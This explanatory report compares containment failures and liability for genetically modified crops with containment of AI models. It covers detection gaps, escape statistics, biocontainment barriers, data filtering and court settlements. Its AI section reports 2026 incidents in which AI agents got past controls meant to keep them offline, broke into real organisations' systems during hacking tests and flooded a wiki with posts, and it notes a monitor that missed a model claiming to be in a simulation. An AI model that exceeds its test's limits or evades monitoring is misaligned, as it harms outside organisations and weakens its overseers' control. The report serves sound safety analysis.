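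Counting each engineered line once per country per year reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If the database counted every European alert separately, Europe's share would rise from about 60 percent to nearly 80 percent.

The database also includes incidents that aren't containment failures, such as missing labels, illegal plantings and feral populations of approved crops. Nine cases are closer to containment failures, because they involve lines that nobody had permission to grow commercially anywhere at the time. They are good evidence that a crop can escape without ever going on sale. But these are only the cases that people found, and the number of lines in trials worldwide is unknown.

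Atici (2014), in *Low Levels of Genetically Modified Crops in International Food and Feed Trade*, reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) surveyed 193 countries and got answers from 64. Of these, 24 had found traces of unapproved GM crops in imports during the previous ten years, 35 had not, and five did not say.

Only a third of the 64 countries, about 21, said their laboratories were fully able to detect GM material. Even if all 21 reported no incidents, another 14 countries also reported none without claiming that ability, so their answers are weak evidence that their imports were clean.

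Linseed (flax) was the crop that countries reported most often, in 55 incidents. Most of these presumably trace back to Triffid, a Canadian flax that persisted after it was recalled. One failure in a seed store can lead to dozens of finds at ports, so a count of finds can greatly overstate the number of failures as well as understate it.

### How three failures came to light

In 2001 ProdiGene, a biotechnology company, grew maize in Iowa engineered to make a vaccine against a pig disease. In September 2002 government inspectors found maize from the previous year's seed growing among soybeans on the same site. Because these plants might have pollinated maize nearby, all maize within 400 metres of the old plot was destroyed.

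At a second site that year, ProdiGene volunteer plants in a soybean field were not discovered until the soybeans had been harvested and stored with others. APHIS destroyed 500,000 bushels, worth about $2.7 million, before anyone could sell them.

Maize is easy to spot in a soybean field, which helped the inspectors. If the farmer had planted maize again, the volunteer plants would have looked like the rest of the crop.

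The seed company Syngenta developed two lines of maize, Bt10 and Bt11, that both resisted insects and tolerated a herbicide. It brought only Bt11 to market, but Bt10 seed got into the Bt11 stocks, and Syngenta's quality control missed it for four years. Farmers had no reason to notice, since the plants had the traits described on the label. Outside testing finally exposed the mix-up. USDA fined Syngenta $375,000, and the EPA fined it $1.5 million.

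The Register lists only four incidents for Bt10, mainly because the European Commission reported on behalf of the whole EU. As a result, Bt10, which was sold by mistake for four years, has fewer entries than LL601 rice, which was found in 28 countries in 2006.

In 2013 a farmer in Oregon sprayed glyphosate on wheat that had sprouted without being planted, and it did not die. Oregon State University and USDA identified the plants as MON71800, a glyphosate-tolerant wheat that Monsanto had stopped developing in 2004. Nobody had sold it, and investigators could not determine how it got into the field. The news disrupted American wheat exports, although no importing country reported finding the wheat in a shipment.

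This find depended on the engineered trait, glyphosate tolerance. Farmers often spray volunteer plants with glyphosate, and the tolerant ones stand out by surviving. Wheat engineered to resist drought or make more protein would have died with the other plants, and the farmer would have had no reason to call a laboratory.

### Genes that nobody can test for

To identify a particular event, a laboratory usually tests for the junction between the inserted DNA and the plant's own, which differs from one event to the next. The laboratory needs the DNA sequence at that junction to design the test, and a sample of the plant to check that the test works. At the trial stage, often only the developer has the sequence or a sample.

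Most regulators, and perhaps all, let a company run field trials without handing over a test that detects the crop. *The GM Contamination Register* notes that laboratories got specific tests for LL601 and Bt63 rice only after someone had reported the contamination. No test for the drug-making crops was available even in 2014, so outsiders who suspected that these crops had got into later harvests could not have checked. USDA relied on developers to supply tests and samples when it asked. GAO found that developers had always cooperated, though the rules did not require them to.

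Laboratories can also screen for stretches of DNA that many engineered crops share. A common one comes from the cauliflower mosaic virus and switches the inserted gene on. A positive result shows that a sample contains GM material, but not which event it came from.

How useful it is to screen for the stretches of DNA commonly used in GM crops depends on what else is in the sample. Nobody was selling engineered flax in 2009, so any positive result in a cargo of flax was alarming. In American maize, a positive result means very little. A pilot study in 2004 found DNA from GM crops in half of the non-GM maize and soybean varieties it tested. An escaped trial event in such a sample would only add to a signal the laboratory already expected. The screen would miss an event built without those common stretches.

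StarLink led the EPA to require a quick test from developers of insect-killing crops when it cleared the crops' built-in pesticide for food. This helps with crops that are close to market, but many crops in trials never get that far.

### Small chances and many trials

Even very good containment fails eventually if people rely on it often enough. Suppose that each trial has a 0.1 percent chance of an escape and that the trials are independent. The chance that none of 1,000 trials has an escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

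1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

If people notice only one escape in ten, the chance of a recorded escape in any one trial is 0.01 percent, and the chance of at least one on record after 1,000 trials is 9.5 percent. By then an escape has probably happened, but the regulator still has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record.

We can also use a record with no escapes to estimate an upper limit on the escape rate. If 1,000 trials produce no recorded escapes and people notice every escape, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. If they notice only one in ten, the limit is about 3 percent.

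Real trials are not independent, because many use the same seed store or contractor, or are hit by the same storm. These shared causes make failures rarer but larger. Suppose the 1,000 trials come in 200 groups of five, and all five trials in a group fail together or not at all. The chance of at least one failure falls to 18 percent, but each failure now involves five trials.

### AI models outside their test environments

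Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack by having it attack a simulated target. They often switch off the safeguards used in the public version to learn what the model can do without them. As in a field trial, safety depends on containment while the developer is still finding out what it has made.

OpenAI's containment of its models failed in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

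The models first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an OpenAI team saw signs of it that month. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the alert to the break-in. Like APHIS with its 11 missing violations, OpenAI held some of the evidence for weeks without recognising the failure.

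The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The tests were meant to run offline, and the instructions told the models they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

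The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew. By then, two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not managed to reach the third.

Outside testers found other failures. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that Irregular had told it of a similar case, in which one of its models attacked a real website through a connection that should have been closed. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another company's. The institute had deliberately connected this test to the internet but had not told the models what they could use the connection for. It detected the activity through monitoring three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

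In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a company statement that neither OpenAI nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

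OpenAI soon began publishing incidents under a new framework, starting with a batch of six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Another four followed in mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of these as critical, and they had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months.

This reporting was voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws the United States has passed so far would not cover these events. American crop developers, by contrast, were legally required to report.

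### Does AI have a denominator?

The published totals for AI count different things. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports how many organisations OpenAI had notified of misaligned agent activity. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent AI model evaluator METR, collects cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention.

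| Source of the count | Total | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published cases, to 16 October 2026 | At least 10 | An episode that OpenAI described publicly |
| OpenAI's notifications, to 26 September 2026 | Over 100 | An organisation that received a warning |
| METR's catalogue | 44 | A documented case of an agent defying its user's intention |
| Anthropic's searches | 4 | An incident in which Claude broke into real systems during a test |

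We can't add these rows together, since some events probably appear in more than one, and we can't use them to rank the companies. The wiki episode could count as one incident or as 17,000. METR's catalogue is the closest equivalent to the GM Contamination Register, and it has a similar bias towards developers and users who look for problems and publish what they find. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public reports usually leave out the records that would explain an incident, such as the agent's written reasoning.

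Only Anthropic's first search gives both the number of break-ins and the total number of runs they were drawn from. It found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The runs were not independent, though, because four of the six break-ins came from repeats of the same test and hit the same company, whose name happened to match the fictional target's.

In August, while assembling records for an investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, but we can't calculate a rate by dividing seven by 141,006, because the seventh run was not among those 141,006 runs.

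Anthropic then ran a much broader search of about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review identified only the same four incidents as serious, which is reassuring about the number of failures. Using all 481 million records as the denominator would be a mistake, however, because they include training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The failure rate would look about 3,000 times lower than one in 23,500, even though containment had not improved.

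The definition of failure is unsettled here too. Axios added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* saying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape", since the connection was already open. Anthropic's total is zero if we count only models that defeat a barrier, but it may be far higher than seven if we count every test with a connection that should have been closed. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly.

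AI developers who keep complete records of their tests can search them again whenever they learn what to look for, as Anthropic did for runs that were months old. This gives them a great advantage over crop regulators, who cannot go back to a field in 2003 and trace where its pollen went.

However, the searches can find only the incidents their tools detect. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's behaviour after the fact, they caught two of the three main incidents. They missed the third, in which the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, because the monitor treated that claim as true.

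Complete records also exist only where the developer runs the model. Anthropic reported that Claude did not copy itself out of the test in any of the first three incidents, so the weights stayed on machines the company could search. People who download an open-weight model keep their own records, if any, so its developer could not count the failures or the runs.

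## Can a crop or a model be built so that escape does less harm?

Plant scientists can build barriers into a crop that let very few transgenes out, but a commercial crop produces so many seeds that some transgenes will probably escape anyway. The best comparable method for AI models is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In tests, this made the missing knowledge much harder to restore, but it would probably not stop a determined, well-equipped person.

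### Barriers inside the plant

In *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming*, Clark and Maselko (2020) review barriers to transgene escape from crops that make drugs or industrial chemicals. They conclude that no single barrier suits every crop.

Male sterility stops a plant from pollinating plants in a neighbour's field, but it can still set seed with another plant's pollen, as the engineered bentgrass did with rabbitfoot grass. A totally sterile plant makes neither working pollen nor seed, so total sterility suits crops that people grow from cuttings or tubers but cannot be used for grain. Clark and Maselko consider total sterility sound "as long as the sterility is not leaky", but they give no leakage rate for either kind of sterility.

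Chloroplasts usually come from the mother plant, so a transgene placed in them should seldom travel in pollen. But Clark and Maselko cite studies that found about 0.4 percent transmission through pollen in species thought to pass on chloroplasts only through the mother. Clark and Maselko don't give sample sizes or say whether the plants grew in a greenhouse or a field, so the figure is only a rough guide. The method also doesn't stop the transgene from spreading through seed, and in 2020 it worked well only in tobacco.

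Another method cuts the transgene out of pollen and seeds but leaves it in the rest of the plant. Engineers put a short marker sequence at each end of the inserted DNA and add a gene for an enzyme that removes everything between the markers. The enzyme gene is active only in pollen, ovules and young embryos. Clark and Maselko wrote that 99 percent removal counted as a good result, so some pollen and seeds can still carry the transgene.

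In *Confirmation of 'Pollen- and Seed-Specific Gene Deletor' System Efficiency for Transgene Excision*, Duan, He and colleagues (2023) report a much better result in tobacco. They made 202 lines with the system and checked the seedlings with a stain that turns blue where the transgene is active. The system did little in most lines. On average, 62 to 65 percent of seedlings still had an active transgene, compared with about 80 percent in lines without the system. But five lines produced no blue seedlings, and the team planted only those five in the field, in seven tests over three years.

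| Setting | Seedlings tested | Seedlings with an active transgene | Highest leak consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 113,362 | 0 | 26 per million |
| Field | 448,078 | 0 | 7 per million |

The field result is a fairer test than the greenhouse result, because the team chose these lines for their perfect greenhouse scores. Only 53,061 of the field seedlings came from engineered pollen on ordinary plants, the route by which the gene would reach a neighbour's crop. For that route alone, the result is consistent with a leak of nearly 60 per million. The stain also does not detect inactive genes, and the team's listed DNA tests cover only 250 seedlings from these lines. The method may work less well in other species, since Duan and colleagues cite a banana trial that removed 88.5 percent of the inserted genes.

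Some rice plants pollinate themselves inside closed flowers. Clark and Maselko cite a line engineered to keep its flowers shut, which had a crossing rate of 0.000 percent in various plots, compared with 0.005 to 0.2 percent for the ordinary variety. They don't give the number of seeds tested, so we can't work out how far above zero the true rate might be.

Engineers can also design seed that does not germinate. The plant carries a gene for a cell-killing toxin and a blocking sequence that keeps the gene off. An external trigger, such as a chemical treatment, starts a chain of reactions that removes the block, and the toxin then kills the seed. If the trigger misses a plant, the block stays in place and the plant's seed can grow normally. Nobody has used this method commercially, and Clark and Maselko give no leakage rate for it.

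### Small leaks and many seeds

Suppose a barrier lets through one seed in 100,000, and a crop produces 100 million seeds. The expected number of escapes is

100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000

A hundred million seeds is less than one for every two hectares of GM crops that farmers planted in 2025. Even the excellent field result in tobacco is consistent with up to about 670 escapes from that many seeds.

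A second barrier of the same strength helps enormously if the two fail independently. The expected number of escapes becomes

100,000,000 × (1/100,000)² = 0.01

or one escape in a hundred such harvests.

This calculation depends on how often the second barrier fails when the first has failed. If one in ten faults that disable the first barrier also disable the second, we should expect about 100 escapes instead of 0.01. If both barriers rely on one chemical treatment that misses 1 percent of the seeds, a million seeds leave the farm with no working barrier. A mix-up in a seed store, like the one that put Bt10 maize on the market, would defeat any number of barriers if the wrong seed contained none of them.

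These barriers reduce the number of plants that escape, but they don't necessarily change the growth factor of those that do. If the growth factor is above one, a single escaped plant may found a population. Breeders can lower the growth factor by linking the transgene to a second gene that puts a wild plant at a disadvantage. Clark and Maselko cite an experiment in which a dwarfing gene cut the reproductive success of hybrids between oilseed rape and a weed to 0.9 percent of the competing weeds' success. If the weeds just replaced themselves, 1,000 such hybrids would leave about nine successors, and those nine would probably leave none. The two genes can be separated during reproduction, so Clark and Maselko suggest putting a disadvantageous gene on each side of the transgene.

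### Why nobody sold sterile seed

Sterile seed would prevent volunteers and feral plants, but no company has ever sold seed with this engineered barrier. Clark and Maselko attribute this partly to public opposition. The technology was originally designed to stop farmers from saving patented seed, and many people believed it would entrench a monopoly of multinational seed companies. Farmers who save part of each harvest, as many do in Mexico, would have had to buy new seed every year.

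Besides facing opposition, sterile seed costs more to produce, needs an external trigger, and is harder for the seed company to multiply. We therefore can't tell whether it would have reached the market if farmers had not objected.

If a barrier also earns money for its owner, the owner has a reason to install it and keep it working. But people then have grounds to suspect that the safety argument is a pretext, and those who bear the cost have a reason to resist. Farmers do accept having to buy some seed again each year, such as hybrids, but hybrids offer higher yields in return. Sterility offers the farmer much less, since most of the benefit of preventing an escape goes to other people.

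The gene-cutting system might cause less conflict. Duan and colleagues point out that its seeds still grow, so farmers could replant them, although the new plants would lack the engineered trait. A farmer who wanted the trait would still have to get new seed from the company.

Keeping an AI model's weights closed raises a similar problem, because it lets the company both cut off people who misuse the model and charge for every use. The protection is real, but outsiders have good reason to want evidence of the danger from someone who does not profit from keeping the model closed.

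### Leaving knowledge out of a model

A developer can't stop people from copying published weights but can limit what the copies can do, so a safeguard in an open-weight model is more like the dwarfing gene than like male sterility. People often remove the ordinary safeguards from open-weight models, so researchers have looked for ones that are harder to remove. Most of the promising ones act during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

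O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Before training some of these models, they removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4 percent of the main collection. A gentler version used a second program to check flagged documents in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

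The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topic, with no measurable loss of unrelated knowledge. The team then tried to teach them the topic with up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

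This protection is strong compared with earlier methods but modest in absolute terms. The retraining took less than a day on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The text collection they used is fairly harmless, and its creators spent more than $200,000 on it and its test questions.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on questions when supplied with a passage that contained the answer. They point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. This is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less convincing for an agent that can search and combine thousands of documents. The team also added a defence that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous text. It helped,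 but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does not reliably prevent tendencies such as writing abusive text. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove hacking skills without also removing the skills needed to defend computers. They report that one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective.

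### Finer filters and active suppression

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens related to a chosen topic from the training data, so a document about farming that briefly mentioned disease would keep the rest of its text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one 30th of the computing power.

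The 7,000 figure reflects how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, and it greatly overstates how hard the subject is to restore. In the retraining test, the largest model needed about 13 times as much medical text as a model that had gone through "unlearning", in which developers train a finished model to forget a topic. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to the computing power used for pretraining.

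Filters also miss some hazardous material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the program O'Brien and colleagues used to check documents caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. At that rate, 20,000 of every million hazardous documents would get through. These misses may matter more for larger models, which can learn from fewer examples.

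Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the harm done when labelling misses some of the text on an unwanted topic. They reserved a small part of the model for the topic, let text labelled with that topic change only the reserved part, and deleted that part after training. Much of what the model learned from unlabelled text on the topic also ended up there. In models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of the topic leaked into the rest of the model as size increased. The method slowed a larger test model's learning of general knowledge by 6 percent.

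In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

| Study | Largest model in the retraining test | Topic | Text needed to restore the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Dual-use biology | Resistance to about 300 million tokens |
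| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as much as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone |

We can't rank the methods by their token counts. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to test questions, while the other teams retrained each model until it predicted text on the topic as well as an unfiltered model. The topics and model sizes also differed. In the Shilov test, strict filtering alone took as much retraining to undo as the reserved section did, 92 million tokens, so the main advantage of the reserved section is that it copes better with labelling mistakes.

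Glarou and Jaggi's result is encouraging because the advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in their smallest model to 20 times in their largest. But restoring the topic in the largest model took 2.09 million tokens, which is 0.01 percent of the text used to pretrain it. That is a smaller share than the smallest model needed, about 0.017 percent. All the models regained the topic within the test. They also warn that their results may not extend to larger models or to dangerous knowledge.

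### Outside tests and deliberate attacks

Developers in both fields often test their own barriers. The team that developed the tobacco system also ran its field trials, and most of the AI results above come from the people who proposed the method. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a safeguard survives retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers find that the best ones last only several hundred steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still a good reason to distrust a developer's own figure.

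Shared tests would make such claims easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results of hostile retraining before release. AI developers have less excuse than crop developers for leaving claims unchecked, because outsiders can download a model and test it within days, while a field trial of a crop takes a season.

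However, a successful test is weaker evidence about a model than about a crop. If 448,000 tobacco seedlings show no leak, the next 448,000 will probably show few or none under similar conditions. A model that withstands nine attacks may fail against a tenth, and someone who wants the missing knowledge will look for that tenth attack.

Natural selection can get plants past a barrier, even though they don't try to defeat it. If a toxin gene kills nearly every seed, the few in which a mutation has broken that gene survive, and they may still carry the transgene. This process depends on chance mutations, whereas a person trying to defeat a model's safeguard can study it, try many methods and learn from each failure.

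An attacker can also undermine the calculation for two independent barriers by choosing a method that defeats both. Only one attacker has to succeed, and small chances add up, as they do in repeated field trials. If 1,000 people each have a 1 percent chance of restoring a model's missing knowledge, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can then publish the altered model for people who could not have made it themselves.

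A crop barrier with a leak rate of one in 100,000 fails in a few seeds and holds in the rest. A model's safeguard doesn't fail this way, because copies of a model are identical and a method that defeats the safeguard in one copy will work on all of them.

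## Who paid when transgenes escaped?

Seed companies have paid at least $2.8 billion over the four best-known American cases in which GM crops turned up where buyers did not want them. Nearly all of that money went to farmers and traders for lost markets. Neighbours who sued over stray GM plants did much worse, and none of the big settlements covered damage to wild plants.

### What a farmer can sue for

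A farmer who finds an unwanted transgene in a field or harvest can sue on several grounds. For negligence, the farmer has to show that someone had a duty to take care, failed to take it, and so caused a loss the law recognises. Private nuisance covers unreasonable interference with the use of someone's land. Trespass covers direct intrusion on land or interference with goods. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product, and in many places the farmer doesn't have to prove carelessness.

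The main obstacle is the economic loss rule. In much of the United States, it stops people from suing in negligence over lost money unless they were also injured or their property was damaged. Courts often give the example of a careless contractor who shuts a bridge. Every shop and hotel on the far side may lose customers, and judges fear that liability to all of them would have no limit. The rule also applies to people who buy a faulty product, because they could have bargained for a guarantee.

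A farmer whose maize loses value when an export market closes is in much the same position as the hotel. *Liability Prevention for Agricultural Biotechnology* (Redick, 2021) reports that farmers sued Monsanto over lost maize sales to Europe, and that in 2003 a federal court in Missouri applied the economic loss rule and rejected their claim. Redick is a lawyer who represents both growers and technology companies.

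### StarLink and LL601

The farmers who sued over StarLink, a maize that US regulators had approved only for animal feed, got around the rule against suing in negligence for purely financial loss by claiming that StarLink had damaged their crops. Moran (2002), in *In Re StarLink Corn Products Liability Litigation*, considered four ways StarLink could have entered the food supply. Farmers could not sue in negligence over contaminated seed they had bought, because they could have negotiated protection from the supplier, or over maize that was clean when they sold it, because they had suffered no damage to their own property. They could sue if StarLink pollen had drifted into their crop, or if their harvest had mixed with StarLink in a lorry or grain store while they still owned it.

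Suppose two farmers each sell 10,000 bushels of maize and the price falls by 10 cents a bushel. Each loses $1,000, but under Moran's ruling only a farmer with StarLink in the harvest could sue for the loss.

Moran also accepted that drifting pollen could be a nuisance. Aventis, the developer, argued that it had no control over the seed after selling it. But its federal licence made it responsible for getting growers to sign contracts and leave a buffer of 660 feet (about 200 metres) around their fields. The farmers alleged that Aventis had told its sales representatives not to bother with these precautions because it expected full approval soon. Federal pesticide law overrode the claim that StarLink was a defective product, so Moran rejected that claim.

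These rulings decided only whether the case could proceed, and Aventis settled before trial. *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (Endres and Johnson, 2011) puts the main settlement at $110 million. About 8,000 Nebraska farmers settled separately for up to $11 million, according to Third World Network's *Farmers US$11 Million StarLink Settlement* (2004). Physical damage had allowed the farmers to sue, but the main settlement set aside no more than $10 million for actual contamination of crops and equipment, according to SeedQuest's *Settlement proposed in non-StarLink corn farmer class action litigations*.

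Consumers who blamed StarLink maize for allergic reactions got a $9 million settlement (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Judge approves $9 million settlement in bioengineered-corn suit*). The settlement is weak evidence that the maize made anyone ill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had tested blood from people who reported reactions and found no sign of an allergy to StarLink's protein.

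The rice farmers had a stronger case, because no regulator had approved LL601 for any use when it turned up in their harvest. In 2009 the judge threw out their claim of public nuisance, which concerns harm to the whole community. But she held that the economic loss rule did not apply, because the farmers had no contract with Bayer covering the damaged rice, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation*.

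Bayer lost every test trial over the next two years. The largest verdict for farmers, in Arkansas, included $42 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff. The state's supreme court upheld the verdict in December 2011. Greenpeace reports that the rice miller Riceland Foods also won $136.8 million.

In July 2011 Bayer offered growers $750 million, on condition that the farmers who accepted had planted at least 85 percent of American rice land. Endres and Johnson explain that farmers could claim for market losses with a government form listing the area they had planted. They didn't have to show that their own rice contained LL601, which would have been very hard five years after the harvest. Redick puts Bayer's total settlements over the rice at more than $1.2 billion.

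### Viptera, legal at home and rejected in China

In 2010 Syngenta began selling Viptera, an insect-resistant maize, in the United States. It had full American approval, but China had not approved it. In November 2013 Chinese inspectors found Viptera's engineered trait in American maize and began turning shipments away. They stopped in December 2014, when China approved the trait.

The maize was the same before and after the approval, so the loss came from a trade rule, not from any harm the gene did. American farmers could legally plant Viptera anywhere, so it escaped only in the sense that nobody kept it out of grain bound for China.

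Farmers who had not planted Viptera sued Syngenta for the fall in maize prices. In a *Memorandum and Order* (2015), Judge John Lungstrum of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas rejected their argument that contamination had caused this loss, because farmers with clean maize had received the same low price. By Moran's reasoning, that could have ended most of the claims.

Lungstrum let the negligence claims continue anyway. He predicted that courts in the relevant states would not apply the economic loss rule here, because the claimants were a definite group in a connected market, public grain prices made their losses measurable, and Syngenta had allegedly foreseen the harm. He also allowed claims from growers of milo, a kind of sorghum whose price follows that of maize.

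Syngenta compared itself to makers of guns and mobile phones, who usually aren't liable for how customers use their products. Lungstrum replied that only a small minority misuse those products, whereas almost every Viptera grower would add to the risk by farming normally. (The distinction also matters for AI models, since most of their users do no harm.) He agreed with the farmers that American approval didn't excuse careless selling, just as a driving licence doesn't excuse careless driving. But he dismissed the claims for private nuisance, trespass to goods and failure to warn (Endres and Schlessinger 2015, *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation*).

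In June 2017 a jury awarded Kansas farmers $217.7 million. Three months later, during a second trial in Minnesota, Syngenta agreed to pay $1.51 billion to settle the claims nationwide.

The settlement is a weaker precedent than its size suggests. Judge Lungstrum wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2018) that a reasonable jury could have awarded the Kansas farmers nothing. He added that an appeals court might have rejected his view of Syngenta's duty, and that at least one other trial court already had. Grabanski (2023) concludes that the law on market losses from GM crops is still unsettled.

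### How much of the loss did the payments cover?

The wheat case was much smaller. After a farmer found Monsanto's unapproved wheat in Oregon in 2013, Japan and South Korea briefly stopped buying American wheat. Monsanto paid farmers $2.1 million and gave $250,000 to wheat growers' associations, according to Clark and Maselko. The payments were small mainly because nobody found the wheat in a shipment and exports soon resumed.

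| Crop | Estimated loss | Payment | Time from discovery to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink maize | $25 million to $290 million for US growers | About $121 million to growers | 2 to 4 years |
| LL601 rice | $741 million to $1.29 billion for the US rice industry | Over $1.2 billion, including $750 million offered to growers | 5 years |
| Viptera maize | $1 billion to $2.9 billion | $1.51 billion, including lawyers' fees | Nearly 4 years |
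| Monsanto's wheat | No reliable estimate | About $2.4 million | Less than 2 years |

The loss estimates are rough, because economists have to work out what the price would have been without the GM crop. The StarLink figures come from *Two Approaches to Measuring the Economic Impact of StarLink*. Greenpeace's *Rice Producers Pay for Accidental Release of Bayer’s Genetically-Engineered Rice* (2010) gives the rice figures, and Greenpeace, as a campaign group, had a reason to prefer high estimates. The Viptera range comes from the farmers' own complaint, as cited in *The Missing Link* (Schlessinger and Endres, 2015). The farmers' lawyers later claimed $5.77 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2017), while Syngenta was expected to argue that a large American harvest had lowered the price.

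Scaling up the Kansas verdict gives another estimate of the Viptera loss. Lawyers for the farmers said Kansas grew about a tenth of the country's maize, which implies a national loss of about $2.2 billion. The settlement was 69 percent of that. Lawyers took a third of the settlement, $503 million, which left enough to cover about 46 percent of the estimated loss. Farmers who had avoided Viptera recovered slightly less than that, because grain handlers, ethanol plants and farmers who had planted it also received some of the money.

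The remaining $1 billion comes to about $5,300 for each of the 191,249 claims that Syngenta's settlement covered, before administrative costs. Payments began in 2020, more than six years after China turned away the first shipments (Tidgren, 2020, *Interim Syngenta Settlement Payments Begin*). About 99 percent of the claims had been paid by August 2021, but the lawyers kept fighting over their fees until August 2024 (Neeley, 2024, *Corn Settlement Legal Fees Fight Wanes*). DeLong, an exporter outside the settlement, was still pursuing its own negligence claim in 2023 (Lungstrum, 2023, *The DeLong Co., Inc. v. Syngenta AG, et al*).

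StarLink farmers each received far less. GMWatch's *StarLink saga still goes on* quotes an estimate of $1 to $2 per affected acre, or about $2.50 to $5 a hectare. Taxpayers also bore part of the loss, because a federal programme topped up farmers' income when the maize price fell below a set level.

Compensation to farmers was only part of Aventis's bill. Clark and Maselko cite an estimate of $500 million for recalling the maize. According to an article on vLex, a legal database, the total could have reached $1 billion, for a product that had brought in less than $1 million.

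### Neighbours who lost

In 2010 wind carried cut GM canola from Michael Baxter's farm in Western Australia onto the organic farm of his neighbour, Steve Marsh. Marsh's certifier withdrew organic status from about 70 percent of his land. Marsh sued Baxter for negligence and nuisance, claiming A$85,000, and lost in 2014 and again on appeal in 2015.

Marsh grew no canola that could have crossed with Baxter's, so his crops were undamaged. The trial judge also thought the certifier had overreacted. Redick, who considers the organic standard unreasonable, says Marsh was left to sue the certifier instead of Baxter.

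Marsh's loss, like the American farmers' loss over Viptera, came from a rule about what buyers would accept. The American farmers were in a stronger position because they were suing a company that had allegedly misled the industry about Chinese approval, and they could share the cost of the case among hundreds of thousands of people. Marsh was suing another farmer, who had grown a legal crop and harvested it in an ordinary way.

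Organic farmers in Saskatchewan, Canada, tried to sue as a group in *Hoffman v Monsanto Canada*, arguing that GM canola had spread so widely that they could no longer grow organic canola. A court refused in 2005 to let the class action proceed, and an appeal failed in 2007. The trial judge found no relationship between the farmers and the companies that would create a duty of care. She also objected that such a duty would conflict with the government's approval of the crop, and that the farmers' losses were purely economic.

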